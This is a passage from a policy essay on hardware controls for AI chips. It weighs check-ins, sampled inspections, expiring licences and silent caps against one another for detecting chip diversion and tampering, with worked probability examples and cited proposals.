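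Updates and repairs give the maker further chances to examine a chip. CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip until its owner installed a patch for a known flaw. Many PlayStation 5 owners kept vulnerable firmware, but chip owners could not do this unless they had already broken the module. If a failed chip goes back to the maker, technicians can look for signs of tampering. An owner who had tampered with a chip would instead replace it or use an independent repairer. Since a few per cent of the chips might fail in a year, this would be only a minor obstacle.

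Inspection is the largest difference, because it gives the regulator information that does not come through the chip's network connection. Auditors, engineers and delivery crews already visit data centres, and a seller can make inspection a condition of purchase.

### When silence becomes evidence

Suppose a regulator requires 100,000 registered chips to check in every month. Smugglers have diverted 100 of them, and none of those check in. In a given month, 1% of the remaining chips also miss their check-in because of broken hardware, network faults or forgetful staff. About 1,100 chips are then silent, and about 9% of those have been diverted.

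In this example, a chip that misses its check-in has a 9% chance of having been diverted, which is far too low to justify a penalty but is a good reason to ask questions. Before the deadline, the chance for any chip on the register was one in 1,000. A diverted chip always misses its check-in and one that hasn't been diverted misses it 1% of the time, so a missed check-in multiplies the odds of diversion by 100.

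If no chip has to check in, honest and diverted chips are equally silent, so silence doesn't change the odds that a chip was diverted. The value of silence as evidence therefore depends mostly on how reliably honest owners report. The table keeps the number of diverted chips at 100 and changes only the share of honest chips that miss the deadline.

| Honest chips that are silent | Silent chips in total | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
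|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 200 | 50% |
| 1% | About 1,100 | 9% |
| 5% | About 5,100 | 2% |
| 100%, because there is no duty to report | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The regulator can improve on these figures by asking owners to account for the chips that missed the deadline. If owners can produce the chip, or a record of its failure, for 90% of those that had not been diverted, only about 100 such chips remain unexplained. Diverted chips then make up about half of the unexplained total.

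Two loopholes would weaken the evidence. If isolated data centres are exempt from reporting, silence from an exempt chip is not evidence of diversion, and a smuggler would want to route chips through a company with an exemption. A smuggler may also arrange for a chip to keep reporting. If 80 of the 100 diverted chips still appear to answer from the right place because someone has extracted their keys, only 20 diverted chips are silent, and they make up 2% of all silent chips.

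The calculation concerns chips that disappear, so it would not help the regulator find a chip whose owner has removed a limit but which still checks in on time from its registered data centre.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors could find such a chip without relying on its reports. If 1% of a large stock of chips are altered and an inspector examines 300 chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is

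1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 chips are about as informative for a stock of 1 million as for one of 100,000. The chance of finding an altered chip depends much more on the share that are altered. If only 100 chips out of 100,000 are altered, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one, and the inspector would need to examine about 3,000 to reach 95%.

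Check-ins can greatly reduce this work when the violation makes a chip go silent. In the earlier example, 9% of the 1,100 silent chips were diverted. An inspector who asked to see about 30 randomly chosen silent chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the owner could not produce.

The 95% figure for 300 chips holds only if inspectors recognise every altered chip. If they miss half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78%. A broken seal or a cut circuit is visible, but an attack on firmware may not be, so inspectors would need to test what software a chip runs as well as examine its case.

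It also assumes a random sample. Examining 100 chips in each of three data centres is much cheaper than examining 300 chosen from across the world. But if there are 100 data centres with 1,000 chips each, and the altered 1% are all in one of them, inspectors who visit three have only a 3% chance of visiting the right one. Advance notice would also spoil the sample, and Rehman notes that nuclear inspections avoid this by being random or at very short notice.

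The worst case is a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how inspectors checked compliance with nuclear weapons agreements. An early system focused on the nuclear sites that countries had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier to investigate suspicious sites that intelligence agencies had identified.

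Baker found no known major failures in the strongest versions of the nuclear systems, which had detected every known attempt at a serious violation. This is encouraging, but Baker's review could not include violations that nobody discovered, and the evidence on iPhones and consoles has the same limitation.

If 1% of chips were altered, a sample of 300 would contain no altered chips about one time in 20. A regulator that found none in a sample of that size, drawn from a stock of 100,000, could therefore not comfortably rule out several hundred altered chips. Whether that is acceptable depends on what several hundred chips can do. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets the goal that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

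Sampling can also deter an owner who would gain from cheating. If breaking the rule is worth $10 million and an inspection has a 95% chance of exposing it, a penalty of about $10.5 million removes the expected profit. If the chance is 26%, the penalty has to exceed $38 million. A government that sees the rule as a threat to its security may not weigh penalties against profit in this way.

### What each choice costs

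Designers of a governed chip can make its permission expire, require it to check in, have it send no reports but keep it open to inspection, or accept that some failures will go undetected. They can also combine these approaches.

An expiring licence limits how long an intact chip can run after it disappears. The loss of privacy is relatively small, since the regulator mainly needs to identify the chip. The main risk is to reliability, because a fault at the licensing office could stop data centres that follow the rules. Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip whose licence has expired keeps 1% of its performance. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would have the capacity of 100 fully licensed ones, which is enough to find a fault but too little to run a business. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also proposes restricting a chip that misses its deadline instead of shutting it down at once.

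Expiring licences also create a political problem, because whoever issues them could withhold them for unrelated reasons. Ansari expects many countries to find that unacceptable. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. A fixed rule inside the chip avoids the problem because it needs no renewal from an outside authority. Expiry also fails if an attacker removes the code that checks the licence, as crackers do with games. The chip then keeps running without renewal, and the regulator may not find out.

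Required check-ins give the regulator some chance of detecting offline circumvention, but owners must disclose more. Even a bare check-in shows that a chip exists and is running, and a location check shows roughly where it is. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, and two colleagues, cited by Ansari, warn that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties. A check-in detailed enough to show what a chip has been computing would be harder still. In other work Ansari cites, Heim and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet verify a customer's workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data.

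CNAS replies that users could prove specific claims about their work without revealing the rest, so reporting need not involve secret monitoring. Check-ins also create work for honest owners, who must explain every missed deadline and may face restrictions because of a network fault.

Prevention and privacy together make a stronger case for silent enforcement than privacy alone. Ammann and Dalrymple write in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that hardware guardrails could pre-empt violations while preserving privacy. If chips check in once a month and a forbidden training run takes three weeks, a report may reach the regulator only after the model is finished. A working guardrail would stop the run on the first day, without outsiders needing to see the owner's data.

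This argument depends on the guardrail working, and the technology is young. *can hardware save us from software*, another LessWrong post, says that developers demonstrated an early prototype of flexible guarantees in November 2024, but that the devices were not ready for deployment and there were no active projects to develop them. Cryptographic proofs that need no special hardware would reduce the risk of tampering, but Ammann and Dalrymple think they currently require far too much computation for AI.

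A silent chip also has to be compared with what governments would do instead. CNAS (2024) warned that without export controls, keeping advanced AI away from malicious users could require an intrusive surveillance regime. Even a chip that reported its location might be more private than such a regime.

Inspection on demand fits well with silent enforcement, because a chip can store its data without sending it anywhere between visits. It also poses little risk to reliability, since a chip keeps working if an inspector is late. However, the owner has to disclose where the chips are and let strangers near valuable secrets. Baker points out that governments have accepted worse, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost at most about what governments already accept for nuclear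 sites, if the rules covered only AI development that needs very large amounts of computing.

For this to work, chips must be tamper-evident. CNAS regards tamper evidence as a feasible next step and thinks it could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible. Ansari concludes that, because nobody can make a chip that a state laboratory cannot open, designers should aim for chips that show when they have been opened.

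Accepting that controls will sometimes fail unnoticed intrudes least on privacy and spares owners deadlines and visits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares hardware controls to door locks, which are worth having even though burglars sometimes get in. By that standard, a cap that stopped most companies from building oversized clusters would be useful even if a few removed it unnoticed. Console makers have relied on much the same reasoning, since signature checks stop most owners from running copied games, including owners who never go online.

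The comparison with door locks is weaker when people relax other precautions because of the lock. Petrie suggests that firmware licences might allow companies to sell chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Suppose a government allows the sale of 10,000 chips on the condition that a silent cap stops them working as one large cluster. A buyer who removes the cap has the cluster that a sales ban would have prevented, and because the cap is silent, the government has no reason to stop approving further sales.
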